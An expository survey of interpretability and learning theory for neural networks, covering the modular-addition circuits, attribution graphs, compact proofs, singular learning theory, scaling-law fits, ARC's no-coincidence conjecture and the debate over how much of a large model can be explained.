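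Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, in which a researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. For the addition network, running all 12,769 pairs would prove this without any understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof with nearly as high a guarantee. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this method to the dispute about rearrangements. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee. A fuller account that drew on both let them prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of their networks, three times as fast as running every case. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

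Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether researchers should expect a single correct account of a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and the best level depends on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that each trained network contains one ideal explanation for researchers to extract.

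This pluralism helps with the Clock and the Pizza, which may share a more abstract description. It helps less with the small networks, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found contradictory explanations. If two explanations imply different effects for some intervention, researchers can run a further experiment to decide between them. But if they imply the same effects for every possible intervention, a follower of Woodward has little reason to care which is right.

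### Attribution graphs

Nobody can inspect every neuron in a large language model for waves. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, describes a method that studies one prompt at a time. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons that do much of its computation between attention steps. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, consists of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas. Most of them are inactive on any given prompt.

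When Anthropic's researchers ran the substitute in place of the original blocks, it predicted the same next word as the original model on only about half of their test prompts. For each prompt, they therefore add back the difference between the substitute and the original blocks as error terms. They also fix the model's attention, which determines how information moves between words, at its values on that prompt. As rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, the features' effects on one another then become linear, so they can be added.

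The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 6 units from a Texas feature, 3 from a feature for capital cities and 1 from an error term. The graph then predicts that switching off the Texas feature would cut the total from 10 to 4. A tenth of the total remains unexplained, because nobody knows what the error term represents.

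The graph's total always matches the original model's on the chosen prompt because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. To test the graph, researchers have to change features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, includes the error terms and lets users set features to any value for such tests.

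Anthropic's researchers applied the method to their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that it first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, a finding Willison highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

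These examples are not typical. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary on a personal wiki, reports that about 25 per cent of prompts yielded satisfying insight. It adds that graphs are hard to read when a feature prevents an output, and that they don't show why the model attends to one word instead of another. The graphs take attention as given, so their predictions can be wrong if changing a feature also redirects the model's attention. Later in 2025 Anthropic's researchers extended the method to trace which features direct attention.

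### Explanation and relabelling

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are already explainable, because a list of every operation from input to output describes a mechanism without gaps. The list's length makes it harder to understand but doesn't make it less of an explanation. On this account, interpretation turns one explanation into another that people understand better.

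Woodward's standard supports the same conclusion. A circuit is useful if it lets a person work out the effect of a change without running the network again, as the five frequencies do for modular addition.

Names for features are easier to misuse. Suppose a researcher notices that feature 4,117 is active when a text mentions Texas, and labels it "Texas". The arrows in the graph would be the same if she had called it "Tuesday", so the label alone explains nothing. To earn it, the feature has to do more than respond to the right texts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something:

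- Information: the pattern varies with the thing it supposedly represents.
- Use: removing that information makes the network worse at tasks that need it.
- Misrepresentation: putting the pattern where it doesn't belong makes the network err in the corresponding way.

The simple predictors of chess concepts in AlphaZero met only the first condition. The Dallas experiment provides evidence for the third, because the labels predicted which wrong answer the model would give. A researcher who knew only the features' numbers could have predicted that the answer would change, but not that it would change to "Sacramento". For this prompt, the graph gives a causal explanation of part of the computation.

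An attribution graph covers only one prompt, however, while the account of modular addition covers all 12,769 pairs of inputs. The Texas features might play no part when someone asks the same model for the state's largest city, and only further experiments could show whether they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to a biologist naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. Anthropic's graphs do include interactions between features, but researchers don't yet have general rules for predicting them on a new prompt.

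## Why training produces one network and not another

Nanda and colleagues showed that their network adds by combining angles on a circle. They did not show why training led it to that method, when other settings of the weights would give the same answers. An explanation at Chomsky's third level depends on the learner's starting point. Engineers specified the network's starting point themselves, so they don't have to infer it as linguists do for a child.

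### The recipe and the trained weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people understand a network's starting point better than any other part of it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture, learning rule and objective (the quantity that training is designed to minimise) for a network that learns to recognise objects. After training on a large set of photographs, the network has millions of learned weights, and nobody can use them to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

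Lillicrap and Kording think that most of the information in a trained network's weights comes from the world, and that much of it can't be compressed. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that knows about balloons has to store them. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a comparable list for Go. Engineers can shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but it is hard to get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks are no easier to understand.

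Lillicrap and Kording also suggest testing whether a description of a trained network is useful by asking if it would let someone write a program that builds the network without training. Modular addition passes this test, because in 2023 Andrey Gromov wrote down formulas for the weights of a two-layer network that performs it. Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism therefore applies to complicated tasks, and even there they allow that a good description may be found.

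Someone who knows the recipe still can't tell what a particular network will do. An engineer may have the code and the training games for a chess network and not know which positions it will misplay. Lillicrap and Kording answer this objection by saying that the recipe is more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change the system. That is true, but engineers usually find out what a change does by retraining the network. The recipe and the data determine the weights much as the rules of chess determine the value of every position, but in both cases finding the result takes a long calculation. A theory of learning would have to let us work out the trained network's organisation from the recipe and the data without running the full training.

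### Deriving the waves in modular addition

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues found such a route for modular addition in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). For one pair of inputs, the margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs. Since doubling every weight raises the scores without changing any answer, the researchers compare only networks whose weights have the same total size. The margin then ranks networks that all fit the data, as Chomsky's evaluation measure ranks grammars that do.

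They make these assumptions about addition modulo a prime *p*:

- The network has one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons. Given *a* and *b*, each neuron adds (*u*ₐ + *v*_b)² × *w*_c to the score of answer *c*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are lists of *p* weights.
- The training data contain every pair of inputs.
- Training penalises large weights very slightly and finds the best possible weights under that penalty. Colin Wei and colleagues had proved in 2019 that the margin of such a network approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero.
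- The size of the weights is the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Any list of *p* numbers is a sum of waves. Let *û*(*j*) be the strength of the wave with *j* cycles in the list *u*, and similarly for *v* and *w*.
2. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, one neuron contributes to the margin in proportion to the sum of *û*(*j*) *v̂*(*j*) *ŵ*(−*j*) over all *j* except 0. A wave therefore helps only if all three lists contain it.
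3. Each term multiplies three strengths, but the neuron's budget limits the sum of their squares. Doubling the strengths uses four times the budget and gives eight times the benefit, so the best neuron spends everything on one frequency. Dividing the budget equally between two frequencies would lose 29 per cent of the benefit.
4. If all the neurons used the same frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. Under the rule about cubes, the network can share its weight among different frequencies without reducing the average margin. The best mixture gives every wrong answer the same score, and this requires all (*p* − 1)/2 frequencies.

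For *p* = 71 there are 35 frequencies. If they count equally, the right answer gets a cosine of 1 from each, for a total of 35, and each of the 70 wrong answers gets a total of exactly −0.5.

The theorem therefore implies, before anyone trains a network, that each neuron will have a single frequency, that all the frequencies will appear, and that the phase of *w* will be the sum of the phases of *u* and *v*. It also gives the largest possible margin, √(2/27) / (√*p* (*p* − 1)), which is about 0.00046 for *p* = 71. When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks, almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency, all the frequencies were present, and the margin approached the predicted value. They also built a network that answers every pair correctly without such regular waves, and it has a smaller margin. The theorem has explanatory adequacy for networks of this kind.

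The theorem explained the waves only after Nanda and colleagues had reported them. It also doesn't fit their transformer exactly, because that network used five frequencies out of a possible 56. When Morwani and colleagues used a more common type of neuron and penalty, most neurons had about 90 per cent of their strength in one frequency instead of all of it. And because the theorem assumes that training covers every pair, it doesn't explain why a network trained on only 30 per cent of them learns the general method.

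The same reasoning works for some other tasks. In one, the inputs are ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer depends on the product of a particular four. The theory implies that each active neuron has weights of equal size on those four inputs and zero weight on the other six. A trained network came close to this.

### The order in which networks learn

Maximising the margin concerns the end of training, but other researchers have tried to derive what a network learns first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this work to Andrew Saxe and colleagues' 2014 analysis of deep linear networks, which only multiply and add.

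The simplest case has one weight going into a hidden neuron and one coming out. The network's output depends on their product *s*, and training should bring *s* to some value *σ*, the strength of the feature in the data. If the two weights start equal, then

d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(*σ* − *s*).

Growth is slow at first because *s* is small, then fast, then slow again as *s* approaches *σ*. The time to reach half of *σ* is about ln(*σ*/*s*₀)/(2*σ*), where *s*₀ is the starting value. If *s*₀ is 0.001, a feature of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.0 and a feature of strength 1 at time 3.5. When the stronger feature is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1 per cent of its final value. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each.

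*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for many features. As the starting weights shrink, features appear strictly one after another, at times proportional to 1/*σ*. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives the same pattern for a class of nonlinear two-layer networks, where a feature's strength is its correlation with the target.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) applies the idea to modular addition. In this theory, inactive neurons turn during each plateau towards whatever would most reduce the remaining error. One of them then becomes active and the loss drops. The theory gives the order, timing and size of the drops in several kinds of two-layer network, and is the first account of the order in which the frequencies appear.

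Something similar happens in transformers. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained GPT-2-style networks on sentences from an artificial grammar and had them predict the last word. The networks first used statistics of three-word sequences, then learned the grammar's rules in stages. How strongly the last word correlates with earlier parts of the sentence helps to explain the stages, but the study doesn't calculate how much data each stage needs.

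The order in which a network learns features depends on the learning rule as well as the data, so an explanation of that order must include both. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, for example, is a rule that favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) shows that training a simple linear classifier with this rule emphasises weak features early and strong ones later.

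Steps in the loss don't show everything a network has learned. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that transformers learning arithmetic acquired some useful features while the loss was hardly moving, and that many of these features later disappeared. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) adds that describing learning as a series of separate steps works best for simple tasks and early training. In larger networks, the steps mix with noise and with changes that involve many neurons at once.

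### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, set out in a 2009 book, gives a different account of stages. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can compute the same function, whereas classical statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different model. Singular learning theory measures how much the weights can vary near a good solution without making it much worse.

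Near the best weights, the volume of settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ* for small *ε*, where *λ* is the *learning coefficient*. If a network has one weight *w* and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*², the settings whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum run from −0.01 to 0.01, and *λ* is 1/2. If the excess is *w*⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and *λ* is 1/4. For a classical model with *d* parameters, *λ* is *d*/2. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) treats a lower coefficient as a sign of a less complex model.

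The theory applies to Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it with each example. After *n* examples, most of the probability lies in the region with the smallest value of

*nL* + *λ* ln *n*.

The first term measures how badly the region fits the data and the second its complexity, much like the two terms in minimum description length. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a learning coefficient lower by 5:

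| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's worse fit | Cost of the complex solution's extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 35 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 42 | 42 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46 | Complex |

The learner therefore jumps from one solution to the other at about 4,170 examples, although nothing special happens in the data at that point. This is another explanation for why learning has stages, and it doesn't require small starting weights.

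Engineers train a network by starting from one setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the loss, which is not Bayesian learning. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to stages in ordinary transformer training is still a conjecture. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to treat training as if it were Bayesian, derive predictions, and test them on real networks.

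In the best-known case, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the loss and estimates of the learning coefficient as a small language model trained. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages they found. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, then formed parts that attend to the previous token. In the fourth stage it began to form *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Hoogland and colleagues couldn't identify the main change in the fifth stage.

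This shows that the coefficient can help find changes that a researcher then has to interpret. But the researchers estimated it from the network's weights during training, whereas Morwani and colleagues derived the waves from the task. So far, singular learning theory is more useful for detecting that a language model has reorganised than for explaining why it acquired induction heads and not something else.

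### A scaling law as a description

The most useful regularity in machine learning has no agreed explanation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the loss on new text by

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the numbers didn't fit it well. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

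| Fit | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The two fits give these predictions for it:

| Part of the loss | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Too few parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
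| Too little data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reduction from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

Both totals mean that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent. But the fits disagree about how much more data would help, so a formula that predicts the loss of existing models quite well could still lead an engineer to a poor decision. The best number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of computation raised to the exponent *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is about 0.45 in the first fit and 0.51 in the second. The corrected exponent is closer to the results of two other methods in the 2022 study, which both gave about 0.5.

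Harvard physicist Alexander Atanasov compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion in Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA*. Simon and colleagues, including Atanasov, say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents.

### Three explanations of the power law

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. A photograph contains millions of numbers, but photographs of a face may vary in only a few independent ways, such as the angle and the lighting. If the data vary in *d* independent ways, a network with *N* parameters can divide the possibilities into about *N* regions, each about *N*^(−1/*d*) wide, and use a linear approximation in each. The error of a linear approximation grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square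 of the error, so the avoidable loss falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). An exponent of 0.348 would require *d* to be about 11.5.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. If the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1 + *q*), and a network with *N* parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to *N*, the loss from the skills it lacks falls as *N*^−*q*. In this account, the power law comes from how often each skill is needed, and the loss curve is smooth because it combines many small jumps.

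This explanation also connects the two exponents. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from *D* tokens grows as *D*^(1/(1 + *q*)), so *b* should equal *a*/(1 + *a*). That gives 0.25 for the 2022 fit, close to the reported 0.28, but 0.26 for the corrected fit, well below the fitted 0.366. The correction therefore counts against the simplest version of the theory, though a version in which rare skills need more parameters or fewer examples might still be right.

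Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the law to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its hidden layers have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in a space of *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the loss from interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, *m*. If depth increases in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as *m*³ and the exponent *a* is 1/3, close to the measured value.

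These explanations differ about which changes would affect the exponent:

| Proposed cause | Exponent *a* | Change that should affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | 4/*d* | Add independent ways in which the data can vary |
| Frequency of skills | *q* | Make rare skills rarer, with the same dimension |
| Superposition | About 1/3 | Widen networks without deepening them, which should give 1/2 |

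Researchers can make all three changes with artificial data and small networks. The answer may still be a combination. Simon and colleagues note that the architecture and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) may also affect the exponents.

Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents from first principles as the decisive test, and say no theory yet passes it across realistic settings. Inferring from the exponent that *d* is 11.5 doesn't count, because *d* has to be measured independently. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the field, explains that predicting even one exponent would be strong evidence for a theory. The exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together, so a theory that got one of them badly wrong would be unlikely to predict it.

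### How near a theory is

Simon and colleagues nevertheless believe that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it *learning mechanics* and compare it to statistical physics. They want it to predict quantities such as the loss and to describe a network's internal representations and final weights.

The sharpness of the loss provides an example of an empirical law becoming an explanation. Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. During training by gradient descent on all the data at once, with a step size *η*, the sharpness usually rises to about 2/*η* and stays there. On a bowl-shaped loss with sharpness *S*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηS*, so once *S* exceeds 2/*η*, each step overshoots by more than the last. In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues showed how these growing oscillations push a network towards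 flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises to begin with in realistic networks.

The theory also lets engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one, if they scale the weights and updates as it prescribes.

Critics doubt that this work has achieved much. *Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field has mostly derived facts that people already knew and, apart from such tuning rules, has done little for engineers. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to do machine learning research, observes that theorists often study simplified models very different from the systems in use, and recommends treating their theories as partial. One reader of the LessWrong post thinks that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about large language models, what is missing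 is probably a theory of the data. The reviewer replies that a network's ability to generalise must also depend on its own biases, and asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

Learning mechanics offers some hope of understanding the algorithm in a particular network, although the reviewer also says it offers none. Simon and colleagues count the derivation of waves in modular addition among their evidence. But that derivation relied on a task with perfect symmetry and a complete list of right answers, and nobody has either for English.

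## How much of a large network can be explained

Researchers can explain nearly everything a small network for modular addition does, but only fragments of what a large language model does. Some think more work will explain the rest, while others think most of a large network has no explanation a person could follow.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, as long as the system's knowledge is not too complex, in a sense nobody has yet defined. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have plenty of time, written notes, software tools and good teaching. The principle fails if networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which no amount of teaching could make people understand.

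They give no argument that the principle is true. They say mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without at least the weak form, and ask others to define the principle properly and prove or refute it. They model it on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory, and they suggest that minds may be universal explainers in a similar way.

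The optimists' argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. A person with enough time and paper could work out GPT-2's next word by hand, but would learn little about why GPT-2 produced it. The argument therefore requires people to be able to understand anything that can be understood, and the universality of computers doesn't establish that.

Four chess grandmasters got better at solving AlphaZero's puzzles after studying examples, so people may be able to learn at least some of a network's unfamiliar concepts. But nobody has found reasons a person could use for most of the moves in a 549-move win from an endgame tablebase.

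### Reasons for coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has a different kind of optimism, based on mathematics. Mathematicians believe, though nobody has proved, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, they would expect to find a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalised this into the principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

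The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that always give different outputs for different inputs. A reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits counts as surprising if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

For *n* = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs ending in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none would be about e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have none. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, which is easy to see from its gates.

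ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every surprising circuit, some hint of moderate length makes the program accept;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no hint does.

"Fast" and "moderate" mean that the running time and the length of the hint grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

A hint is weaker than a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. If it could never wrongly accept a circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that most experts think is false. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers agree that NP = coNP is probably false. They also report that the small surprising circuits they generated had obvious structure, but they don't know whether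 large ones would too.

A trained network is surprising in a similar way, since its loss is far lower than a random network's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) infers that something in the weights must explain the low loss. But ARC does not expect people to understand the explanation, and thinks it would be unsafe to rely on them understanding it. It suspects that an explanation need not be much longer than the circuit it explains. For a network with 100 billion weights, that could still mean hundreds of billions of symbols. ARC's conjecture could therefore be true even if Explanatory Optimism is false.

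A reason may also exist even if no one can find it in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes a plan to avoid this problem by recording structure as it enters the weights during training. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

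### Facts that are true for no reason

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has long argued that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. In *The Halting Probability Omega* (2006), he describes a theory as a program that computes the facts, and he thinks it explains them only if it is much shorter than they are.

His example concerns whether programs eventually stop. For 1,000 programs, a list of answers takes 1,000 bits, but ten bits are enough to state how many of them stop. We can then run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and we know that the rest never will. Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program will stop if its bits are chosen by tossing a coin, encodes the answers without any such redundancy. A theory that takes *N* bits to state can settle only about *N* bits of Ω, so the theory is no shorter than what it explains. Chaitin's *Epistemology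 as Information Theory* therefore calls these bits "true for no reason", meaning no reason simpler than the bits themselves.

In *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, an email discussion among logicians, one contributor objects that the bits have a reason, which is that certain programs stop and others don't. Another points out that every bit is provable from some set of axioms. Both are right, but an axiom is no simpler than the bit if all it does is state that bit, so Chaitin's qualified claim still holds.

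A critic of ARC argued similarly that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied that ARC expects reasons only for coincidences that chance can't account for. For example, ten bits are enough to specify any of 1,024 statements. If each statement has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true, and nobody needs to explain why. The bits of Ω look like coin tosses, so no single bit is surprising in this sense, and Chaitin and ARC can both be right.

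A language model probably contains both kinds of fact. Its low overall loss is surprising, but it also stores many arbitrary details, such as Lillicrap and Kording's example that clowns often hold balloons. One commenter asked ARC whether "the network has learned a compressed lookup table" would count as an explanation. If the explanation included the whole table, a checking program might accept it, but a person would find it about as hard to use as the weights.

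### The sceptics' arguments

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to prove that nobody can fully explain a language model:

1. Suppose that somebody could.
2. A set of human-readable rules would then describe the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, a program of if-then rules of the kind that engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing specialists.
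4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument depends on what "human-readable" means. If a list of a hundred billion simple instructions counts, step 4 fails, because the model's own arithmetic is such a list and is exactly as capable as the model. If the rules must be few enough for a person to grasp, step 4 is more plausible. But the history of expert systems shows only what engineers could write down after interviewing people, not what they could write down after studying a trained network.

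Cheng also concludes that the valuable capabilities are precisely the unexplainable ones, which is much stronger than saying that some capabilities are unexplainable. The modular-addition network is a counterexample to any general claim of this kind, because researchers have explained its one valuable capability.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and a program can print a complete copy of its own code, so the theorem does not support Cheng's claim that a language model cannot explain itself. Cheng does accept that local explanations have scientific and safety value.

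Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more practical case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that nobody should expect to compress a huge network into an explanation simple enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work on individual neurons and circuits have produced little of use. Scientists usually study complex systems such as the weather through large-scale patterns, and they recommend studying networks the same way, by finding and altering broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

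Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on the premise that mechanistic research must build its account up from the smallest parts. If a network has summary variables that follow their own rules, as some cellular automata do, an account of those variables could be both short and causal. Hendrycks and Hiscott are looking for such variables. They doubt one way of explaining networks, whereas Cheng doubts that networks can be fully explained at all.

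### Scoring an explanation by a proof

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much an explanation covers. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues introduced compact proofs, which provide one such measure. A compact proof uses an explanation to prove a minimum for the network's accuracy. The researchers score the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close that minimum is to the true accuracy.

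They tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They trained the networks from 151 random starting points and devised 102 kinds of proof. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can check each possible largest number against only the other numbers most likely to draw attention away from it. That reduced the work to nearer 64³, or about 262,000, cases and still guaranteed an accuracy above 90 per cent, compared with a true accuracy of about 99.9 per cent. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy, but the shortest proofs guaranteed a much lower accuracy.

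The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are effectively random, the terms usually add up to about 1 in either direction. But a proof has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which would add up to 10. If the right answer leads its rivals by 5, the network will almost never be wrong, but nobody can prove it this way. The problem gets worse in deeper networks, because the errors of one layer feed into the next.

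The method has worked on modular addition as well as on the networks that combine rearrangements. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues' account lets researchers bound what a layer does in time proportional to the layer's number of weights.

### Estimates without samples

ARC avoids the worst case by treating the leftover terms as random unless somebody finds a reason not to, which gives an estimate rather than a proof. Its researchers conjecture that such a calculation can always do at least as well as running a network on random samples, if they know how the network was trained. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, suggests that the conjecture could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

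*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for networks with random weights. For example, suppose a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from averaging 100 random samples will typically be off by about 0.06.

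For a whole network, the researchers start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the mean of every neuron and how the neurons vary together. They also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation longer. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, this method takes about *n* times less computation than sampling on a network of width *n*. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial.

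In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The methods were especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. For probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, their typical error was below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

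Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks, which have no learned structure to explain. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. Their broader conjecture implies that somebody could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play, but nobody can do anything like that yet.

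### Training networks to be easier to explain

Engineers can also design a network to be easier to explain. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In that circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred and another registers whether it was single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second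 to copy its type.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that extra text would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong. They then tested such inputs and confirmed this.

At a given size, sparser models were less capable, which fits the sceptics' view that a network must lose some ability to become easier to understand. But this trade-off improved in larger models. The computation needed for training is a bigger problem at present. Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that the first helps to explain the second,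 but that work is preliminary.

### Usefulness or full understanding

Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of modular addition, no longer thinks full reverse-engineering should be the field's main goal. In December 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described a "pragmatic" programme. They propose to start from a practical problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. The simple methods include questioning the model and reading its written reasoning.

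Their own results from earlier that year had pushed them in this direction. They had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A plain linear probe (a weighted sum of the activity) worked better on unfamiliar kinds of request than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, although people find the features easier to interpret.

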